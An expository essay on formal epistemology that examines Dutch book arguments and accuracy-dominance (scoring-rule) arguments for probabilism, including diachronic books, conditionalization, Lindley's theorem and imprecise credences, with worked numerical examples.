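A person with credence 0.6 in rain may refuse to bet, perhaps because they dislike gambling or need the money. A willing bettor may quote a price that differs from their credence to outwit the bookmaker. De Finetti worried about both problems. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, takes this as evidence that de Finetti used bets to measure credences, not to define them. If a credence were simply a betting price, the price could not misrepresent it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*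 considers an intermediate view, on which a person's dispositions to choose are part of what we mean by their degrees of belief.

A common reply is that the bookmaker is only an illustration. Ramsey wrote that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd", and only then mentioned the cunning bettor. Skyrms calls the bettor a dramatic device and the book a symptom of a deeper incoherence. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the underlying fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different values at the same time. Skyrms's bookmaker does this by valuing the same gold at two ounces and at four. Refusing to trade would protect the gold but leave the valuations inconsistent.

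The philosopher David Christensen wanted a conclusion about beliefs alone. He held that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would take them, and that credences that sanction a sure loss are defective. In 2004 he restricted this claim to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally, and then argued that any credences defective in a simple agent are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even a simple agent's credences sanction bets only in combination with the agent's preferences, so the defect may lie in the combination. This objection seems right, and it narrows the argument's conclusion to credences that guide choices.

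Brian Hedden found a further gap. The usual rule for finding a fair price assumes that the credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. In the weather example, a bet on rain bought for 60 cents gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. If the agent weights each outcome by their own credence in it, they get 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so they should turn the bet down. They break even at a price of 50 cents. The two bets then cost $1 and return $1, so there is no sure loss, although the credences still add up to 1.2.

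A defender can answer that the agent gets 60 cents by weighting the $1 prize first and subtracting the price afterwards. The value of the bet then depends on when the agent subtracts the price, which looks like the absurdity Ramsey had in mind. But an agent who always uses the same one of these two methods does not have a divided mind.

### Bets in combination

In 1986, Frederic Schick objected to the step from the values of single bets to the value of a package. In Armendt's example, you have $2, the bus costs $1, and you would prefer a $6 cab. You might risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, or take the same bet on a five. You would not take both, because if you lost both you would have to walk. So you can consistently value the package at less than the sum of its parts.

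The argument needs two equations. If p and q cannot both be true, then

value of bet on p + value of bet on q = value of the two bets together = value of a bet on "p or q".

Consistency supports the second equation, because the package and the joint bet pay the same in every case. Schick rejects the first equation. The person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could price each bet at 60 cents but the pair at $1, and would then refuse to pay $1.20 for the pair.

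One reply is that the bus example only shows that dollars are a poor measure of value. Skyrms compares it to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which yields less than two quarts of liquid but does not refute arithmetic. If the payoffs are in units of utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome, they already reflect how bad it is to walk home. Armendt adds that a person who gives extra weight to a combined loss should also give extra weight to doubling the stake on a single bet. Such a person has already rejected the assumption that credences stay the same whatever the stakes. He concedes that this does not cover the opposite case, in which a package is worth more than its parts. For example, someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks.

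Skyrms also adapts an argument from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that does not add up the prices of bets in a package. Suppose our agent, who values a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on no rain at 60 cents each, values each extra cent equally and does not otherwise care about the weather. They are offered a gamble that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if it lands tails and it stays dry. Whatever the weather, the gamble has a 50% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 50 cents to them. But whichever way the coin lands, the gamble becomes a $1 bet on rain or a $1 bet on no rain, so it is also worth 60 cents to them. The agent therefore values the same gamble at both 50 and 60 cents.

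This answers Schick better than the original Dutch book does, because it assumes only that a gamble worth the same amount in every case is worth that amount overall. Skyrms accepts that it still relies on a theory of utility, and says that serious critics must question utility theory itself. The argument so understood shares its foundations with Ramsey's other route to probability, which derives credences from rules for rational preference.

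### Sure gains and unknown truths

Alan Hájek noticed that the agent who would buy both weather bets for $1.20 would also sell both for $1.20, pay out $1 and keep 20 cents. Reversing every bet in any Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, which agents who obey the axioms can't get. Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a "Czech book". The chance of a sure gain seems to be as good a reason to break the axioms as the risk of a sure loss is to obey them.

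His repair is to let agents accept any bet they consider fair or favorable. A person with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will then buy both bets at 40 cents each, paying 80 cents for a certain $1. Everyone can now make sure gains, but only people who break the axioms can suffer sure losses, because a set of bets that each have an expected gain of zero or more can't lose in every case. This removes the symmetry, so the repair works, but it does not show that incoherent prices are always unprofitable. Skyrms imagines an agent who knows that the only bettor around will make the Dutch book bets in reverse, and who would therefore profit from posting incoherent odds.

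Another difficulty is that the axioms require perfect logic. Someone who has not done the arithmetic might reasonably have credence 0.5 that 8,051 is prime. In fact it is 83 × 97, so a bet that it is prime can never pay out, and paying 50 cents for one is a sure loss. Ian Hacking pressed this objection in 1967, on the grounds that no one knows all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who had to quote a price for the bet might even do better to guess 0 or 1, because one of those prices is safe, although 0.5 fits their evidence better.

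One can reply that the axioms describe an ideal reasoner, like Jaynes's robot, and that a person may fall short of the ideal without being foolish. Richard Pettigrew's version of the argument (2020) counts only losses that occur in every case possible as far as the agent knows. By this standard, the person with the weather bets is still at fault, but the person with the prime number is not. The conclusion is also weaker, because credences then have to respect only the logical relations the person has recognized.

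### Separate buying and selling prices

In the original set-up, the bookmaker decides whether the agent buys or sells a bet, so the agent needs one price for both. Real traders usually quote separate buying and selling prices. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of probability on this practice. In his theory, a person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each bet.

Suppose someone will buy the $1 bet on rain for at most 30 cents and sell it for at least 50. They will buy the $1 bet on no rain for at most 50 cents and sell it for at least 70. Buying both bets costs them at most 80 cents and returns $1. Selling both brings in at least $1.20 and pays out $1. They cannot suffer a sure loss, yet they have no single credence in rain. In general, an agent avoids sure loss if at least one probability function fits between their buying and selling prices, and usually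 many do. Philosophers call beliefs represented by such a set of functions *imprecise credences*.

Shafer's example fits this pattern. A person with no evidence about life near Sirius has belief 0 in life there and belief 0 in its absence, so they will pay nothing for a bet on either side and will sell either bet only for the full $1. No bookmaker can take money from them, so the Dutch book argument does not exclude the two-number view that Cox's first requirement ruled out. Excluding it requires the further assumption that a rational person always has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet.

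Adam Elga gave another argument for precision. Suppose the person above is offered the bet on rain for 40 cents and then the bet on no rain for 55. Both prices are above their buying limits, so they may refuse each bet as it comes and miss a certain profit of 5 cents. Elga claims that a rational agent must accept at least one bet in such a series, and that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise credences guarantees this. But missing a sure gain is a different failing from accepting a sure loss, and a person who knows that both offers are coming could consider them together.

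### Updating and changes of mind

All the bets so far concern credences at one time. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Recall the person waiting for a parcel. Their credence that the tracking page will show "in transit" is 0.41, and their credence that the parcel has left, given those words, is about 0.66. Suppose they plan to settle on 0.5 if they see the words. A bookmaker who knows the plan proceeds as follows:

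1. Before the page loads, the bookmaker sells them a bet that pays $1 if the parcel has left, for 66 cents, with a refund unless the page shows "in transit".
2. The bookmaker also sells them, for 6.5 cents, a side bet that pays 16 cents if the words appear. This is fair, because 0.41 × 16 is about 6.5.
3. If the words appear, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at the new price, 50 cents.

If the words appear, the person loses 16 cents on the first bet and recovers 16 cents from the side bet, which cost 6.5 cents. If the words do not appear, they get the refund and lose the side bet, so they are 6.5 cents poorer either way.

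Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know the plan in advance. If the person were going to settle on 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would need to take the opposite side of every bet. The bookmaker has no guaranteed profit against someone who has no plan, or who plans to conditionalize and then changes their mind. At most, then, the argument shows that it is irrational to plan to update in a way other than conditionalizing.

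Christensen doubts that bets at different times reveal any inconsistency. Two friends with credences of 0.66 and 0.5 in the same claim could jointly lose money to a bookmaker, and neither would be irrational. His best example concerns Reflection, a principle that van Fraassen defended with a similar set of bets. Reflection requires your present credence in A, given that your future credence in A will be r, to be r. Suppose you have just taken a drug that will convince you within an hour that you can fly. Reflection then requires you to be confident now that you can fly, given that you will later be confident of it. You obviously shouldn't be, even though violating Reflection exposes you to a sure loss over time.

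Skyrms locates the fault in Lewis's case at a single moment, before the page loads, when the person is committed to two prices for the same refundable bet: 66 cents if they buy it immediately and 50 cents if they wait until they see the words. This answers Christensen when the person endorses their own plan, unlike someone who has taken the drug, who doesn't endorse their future belief. It doesn't cover unplanned changes in belief, because someone who simply sees "in transit" and settles on 0.5 has violated conditionalization without ever having two prices at once.

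Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that even people who conditionalize can face a sure loss if the things they might learn overlap. Suppose a friend rolls a fair die and will truthfully tell you either "at most four" or "at least three". Your credence that the die shows three or four is 1/3 now and will rise to 1/2 whichever you hear. You would sell a $1 bet on three or four for 33 cents today and buy it back for 50 cents later. You can avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the fact that your friend chose to say "at most four", because your friend will make only one of the two reports. The argument therefore supports conditionalization only when you will learn exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence.

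### Jaynes on betting

Jaynes agreed with de Finetti about the rules of probability but rejected this way of justifying them. *De Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique* (Velupillai, 2015) calls his objections, which appear in Appendix A of *Probability Theory*, "aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic". Jaynes found it inelegant to base logic on the hope of profit. He also thought that betting directs attention to the opinions people happen to have, which he considered a matter for psychology, rather than to what their information justifies. Finally, he argued that rules which avoided sure losses but were inconsistent in Cox's sense would be useless, because different ways of doing a calculation would give different answers.

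Velupillai tries to defuse this critique and calls Jaynes's remarks misguided. Berkovitz's reading of de Finetti provides one reply to the second objection. On that reading, de Finetti expected people to form their probabilities by reasoning rigorously from all the available information, and he used bets only to measure those probabilities. But de Finetti also held that this reasoning always involves subjective judgment, so two careful people with the same information could still disagree, whereas Jaynes wanted principles that would rule out such disagreement.

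The third objection is weaker. On a finite domain, an agent with a single price for every bet, including refundable ones, can avoid all Dutch books only by obeying the sum and product rules. So the inconsistent but unexploitable rules that worried Jaynes cannot arise in this setting.

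## Accuracy arguments

Jaynes disliked basing logic on the hope of profit, and the philosopher James Joyce objects to Dutch book arguments for a similar reason. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), he argues that a betting loss gives people a practical reason to obey the probability axioms, but that probabilism needs a reason that concerns the beliefs themselves. His reason is that credences that violate the axioms are further from the truth than they have to be.

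A *scoring rule* is a formula that measures how far credences lie from the truth. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It assigns 1 to a true proposition and 0 to a false one, squares the difference between each credence and the proposition's value, and adds up the squares, so a lower score means more accurate credences.

The person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, who loses 20 cents to a bookmaker in any weather, gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the penalty is the same. Someone with credence 0.5 in each gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The 0.5 credences are closer to the truth in every possible case, which philosophers call *accuracy dominance*, and the first person can discover this without knowing anything about the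 weather.

In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce uses such a score to evaluate beliefs from outside, rather than to penalize the person who holds them. He doubts that people choose their credences at all.

### The dominance theorem

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if anyone with probabilistic credences expects those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score has this property. If your credence in rain is p, your expected penalty for holding some credence x is

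p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is smallest when x = p. With p = 0.6, for example, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.2425 for a credence of 0.65.

De Finetti proved a dominance theorem for the Brier score. He presented it alongside his betting argument, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that the two lead to the same concept of coherence. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the theorem to every continuous, strictly proper rule, provided that one scores finitely many propositions separately and adds up the results. It has two parts:

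1. If someone's credences break the axioms, some probabilistic credences score strictly better in every possible case.
2. If someone's credences obey the axioms, no other credences score at least as well in every case.

The second part follows from strict propriety. If some rival credences did at least as well as the person's own in every case, then the rival's expected penalty, calculated with the person's probabilities, would be no higher than that of the person's own credences. Strict propriety rules that out.

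The first part has a geometrical proof. On a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other, the truth lies at the corner (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't. The credences that obey the axioms form the straight line between these corners, because they add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). The step between them meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner equals the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner plus the squared length of the step (0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02). Moving to the nearest point on the line therefore brings the credences closer to both corners.

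With more propositions, the possible cases are corners of a higher-dimensional cube. Every probability function is a weighted average of these corners, so the probabilistic credences fill the solid shape between them. Moving from any point outside the shape to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every one of these corners. For other strictly proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure that satisfies a similar inequality.

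Later work relaxed the conditions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found the weakest condition that can replace continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the theorem also holds when the total penalty is not a sum of separate scores. Infinite sets of propositions are harder because the penalties may add up to infinity. Mikayla Kelley and Michael Nielsen have proved versions of the theorem for some infinite sets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, instead ask whether a rival beats any finite batch of the forecasts, much as the Dutch book argument considers only finite sets of bets.

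### Choosing the score

The result depends heavily on the score. If we add up the absolute differences between credences and truth values instead of their squares, the person with 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 whatever the weather. The person with 0.5 and 0.5 also gets 1.0, so neither dominates the other.

With three possibilities, credences that break the probability axioms can even get a lower absolute-error penalty than credences that satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three propositions of which exactly one is true. Credences of 1/3 in each get a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever one is true, while credences of 0 in each get a penalty of only 1. A defender of probabilism must therefore justify rejecting absolute error without assuming probabilism.

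Joyce tried to supply one in 1998 with axioms for measuring inaccuracy. One axiom requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, their midpoint is less inaccurate than either. Joyce's reason was that if a change in your credences does not improve accuracy, going the same distance further in the same direction should not improve it either. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), replied that the axiom does not follow from this reason. Under absolute error, the pairs (0.4, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6) all have an inaccuracy of 1.0. Going further never improves accuracy, which fits Joyce's reason, but the midpoint is no more accurate than the ends. Maher found another axiom equally implausible and showed that the argument fails without these two axioms. Joyce conceded in 2009 that some of the axioms lacked a good justification.

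He then argued for strict propriety more directly. For any probability function, a person could have evidence that makes it the only rational response, for example by learning that it gives the objective chances. If some other credences looked at least as good from that point of view, the person could rationally switch to them, and the original credences would not be the only rational response. Hájek objects that some probability functions assign probabilities to claims about the chances themselves, and it is not obvious that any chance function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the objection might extend to ethical and mathematical claims, which do not seem to have chances either.

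A worse problem is that the argument protects only probability functions. Suppose a god tells someone that the only rational response to their evidence is a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. By parallel reasoning, a good score should protect these credences too. Replying that no evidence could make them rational assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. But no score can protect both this pair and the pair 0.5 and 0.5. Someone who weights the two outcomes by 0.6 and 0.6 ranks all credences exactly as someone who weights them by 0.5 and 0.5, so they cannot each expect their own credences to be uniquely best. We have to decide which pair to favor, and strict propriety favors the one that obeys the axioms. The charge of circularity therefore seems fair against this version of the argument.

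Robbie Williams and Richard Pettigrew have a better defense, based on Ramsey's remark that if you are going to have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best one is the proportion that are. Their test generalizes this by requiring that, when a person has the same credence in every proposition in a set, the most accurate value is the fraction that are true. When one of three propositions is true, the best uniform credence is 1/3 under the Brier score, which passes, and 0 under absolute error, which fails. Together with continuity and additivity, the test singles out the strictly proper scores. It is less obviously circular because it doesn't rely on what anyone expects of their own credences. But it uses frequencies, which already obey the axioms, as the standard for degrees of belief, and a skeptic may ask why beliefs should follow frequencies.

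Ben Levinstein, building on work by Schervish, measures the accuracy of a credence by the average payoff of the decisions it would lead to. The resulting scores are strictly proper. This justifies the premise, but it also brings back the practical stakes that Joyce wanted to avoid.

Strict propriety also assumes that people weight possible penalties only by their probabilities. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that only two kinds of rule stay proper for every degree of risk aversion. The first kind treats all credences strictly between 0 and 1 alike, and the second depends only on whether a credence is above or below one half. Both kinds score 0.6 and 0.7 the same, so neither is strictly proper. One can still design a score for a person whose attitude to risk is known, but the right measure of accuracy would then vary from person to person. The dominance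 step still holds, since even a very cautious person should prefer a penalty that is lower in every case.

### Lindley's wider class of scores

In 1982 the British statistician Dennis Lindley worked out what the argument still establishes without strict propriety. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari 2023) explains that Lindley assumed that the total penalty is a sum, that rational credences are undominated, and that there is one rational value for propositions certain to be true and another for those certain to be false. He also required the score to be smooth, which excludes absolute error because its slope jumps at 0 and 1.

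Let s′(x, 1) be the rate at which the penalty changes with the credence x when the proposition is true, and s′(x, 0) the rate when it is false. Lindley proved that undominated credences need not be probabilities themselves, but that they become probabilities under the transformation

P(x) = s′(x, 0) / (s′(x, 0) − s′(x, 1)).

For the Brier score, P(x) = x. If we use fourth powers instead of squares, P(x) = x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³). In the earlier example of three propositions, exactly one of which is true, credences of 1/3 in each get a penalty of about 0.222 whichever one is true, whereas credences of about 0.44 get only 0.173. The credences with the lower penalty add up to 1.33, but the formula converts each of them into 1/3.

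This conclusion closely resembles Cox's, that plausibilities are isomorphic to probability. Lindley reaches it without the function F or a density condition on the domain, and his score determines how credences convert to probabilities, which Cox leaves open. His theorem also covers the product rule for conditional credences. No one-to-one relabelling makes Halpern's plausibilities obey that rule, so they are dominated under every one of Lindley's scores whose transformation is one-to-one. Unlike Cox, however, Lindley has to assume that a sum of penalties measures what is good about beliefs.

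Molinari reports the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's two readings of the theorem. If numbers only represent comparisons such as "Sally believes A more than B", then 0.44 on one scale and 1/3 on another can describe the same belief, and Lindley has shown that all rational beliefs are in effect probabilistic. If the numbers describe something more about belief, the theorem shows how much stronger the assumptions must be to reach full probabilism. Jaynes, who compared probability to the Kelvin scale, would presumably prefer the first reading.

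### Planning to conditionalize

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach to cover updating. They proved that under any strictly proper score, a person with probabilistic credences minimizes the expected penalty of their later credences by planning to conditionalize. The person waiting for the parcel has a credence of about 0.66 that it has left, given the words "in transit". Planning to settle on 0.5 instead adds (0.66 − 0.5)², or roughly 0.025, to the expected Brier penalty for that credence if the words appear. They give the words a probability of 0.41, so the plan raises their overall expected penalty by about 0.01.

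Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) argue for a stronger conclusion in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. A plan with poor expected accuracy might still turn out to be accurate. They therefore add the penalty for a person's present credences to the penalty for the credences that the plan will produce. If the plan is not to conditionalize, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total penalty in every case.

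We can check this for the parcel by scoring three numbers. They are the credence that the words will appear (0.41), the credence that the words will appear and the parcel has left (0.27), and the planned credence that the parcel has left if the words appear (0.5). We score the third number only if the words appear. The alternative numbers are 0.43, 0.2322 and 0.54, which fit conditionalization because 0.2322/0.43 = 0.54.

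| Case | Penalty with the original numbers | Penalty with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Words appear, parcel has left | 1.131 | 1.126 |
| Words appear, parcel has not left | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| Words do not appear | 0.241 | 0.239 |

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in the theorem's converse, which says that nothing dominates a person who plans to conditionalize. Suppose someone gives a possibility credence 0 and plans to become certain of something false if they learn that the possibility is true. The definition of conditionalization doesn't constrain how people respond to evidence with credence 0, so this absurd plan counts as conditionalizing. Yet a more sensible plan does better in that case and equally well in the others. Nielsen proved corrected versions of the converse, so the argument still holds.

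Both arguments assume that the person knows in advance which propositions they might learn, that exactly one of these is true, and that they will learn that one and nothing more. Nielsen, who makes the same assumption, admits that it is "not really philosophically defensible". This assumption fails for the friend who reports either "at most four" or "at least three" about a die. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2016 that planning to conditionalize on having received the evidence gives the best expected accuracy in such cases. This plan also avoids the Dutch book. The standard arguments also assume that people become certain only of truths, but Pettigrew (2020) extends the dominance argument to people who may become certain of something false.

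The two theorems also support different requirements. Greaves and Wallace take a person's present credences as given and say how to plan from them. Pettigrew and Briggs criticize only the combination of credences and plan, so the person could fix it by changing either one. They compare someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying the tickets would have been better in every case, but changing one's mind is not irrational. Like Lewis's Dutch book, the argument therefore gives little reason to criticize someone who planned to conditionalize but settles on 0.5 after seeing the words.

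### Evidence and influence

Accuracy may not be the only thing that matters in a belief. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates this pair under the Brier score has a value other than 0.7 for heads, so a guaranteed gain in accuracy seems to require ignoring the evidence. A good reply in this case is that a 0.7 chance of heads implies a 0.3 chance of tails, so the evidence never supported 0.6. The general worry remains, and Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that beliefs should be judged by accuracy alone.

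Greaves and Michael Caie raised a different problem in 2013, which is that having a credence sometimes changes the facts. Suppose a mind reader will make X true if your credences are 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X. For any other credences, the mind reader will make X false if your credence in X is above 0.5, and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate the first pair, with penalties of 0.045 against 0.05 if X is true and 1.445 against 1.45 if it is false. But if you adopt them, X will be false, and your penalty will be 1.445 instead of 0.05. Any probabilistic credences will give you a penalty of at least 0.5.

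Joyce and Pettigrew accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the rational credences here, and they apply the dominance principle only when a person's credences do not influence the facts. Jason Konek and Levinstein keep the principle for beliefs. They argue that beliefs, unlike actions, are supposed to fit the world rather than change it, so a belief should get no credit for making itself true. Caie concludes that the accuracy argument fails. The first response seems the most natural if accuracy is what matters, since the mind reader makes the improper credences more accurate. Under that response, probabilism still holds for the weather and the parcel but has exceptions.

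### Imprecise credences

Someone who would pay at most 30 cents for a $1 bet on rain, but would sell it only for 50 cents or more, has imprecise credences, and their probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.5. Under a strictly proper score, a person with precise credences gets the best expected score only by reporting those credences. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no real-valued score does the same for imprecise credences.

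Schoenfield's simpler version concerns one proposition and its negation. Suppose an imprecise state gets some penalty if it rains. The penalty in that case for a precise credence in rain falls continuously to zero as the credence rises from 0 to 1, so some precise credence will normally get the same penalty as the imprecise state. If the imprecise state had a lower penalty when it stays dry, it would do better overall than that precise credence, which would contradict Schoenfield's assumptions. The precise credence therefore does at least as well in both cases, so accuracy can never require anyone to be imprecise.

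Konek responds by giving up the single score. On this view, a score for imprecise credences also reflects an attitude to the risk of error, and each legitimate score favors its own family of imprecise states. Konek therefore requires only that every coherent imprecise state do best under some legitimate score.

The impossibility result counts against imprecise credences only if the accuracy of each state of belief must be a single number. Any two states would then be comparable in accuracy, much as Jaynes's first desideratum makes any two propositions comparable in plausibility. People with imprecise credences reject that kind of comparability from the start. For the person whose credence in rain is the range from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected Brier penalty of a credence of 0.4 is itself a range, from 0.22 to 0.26, so they may be unable to say which credence they expect to be most accurate. The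 result therefore shows more about the limits of the method than about whether imprecise credences are irrational, although it does prevent their defenders from using a single real-valued score to show that accuracy requires them.
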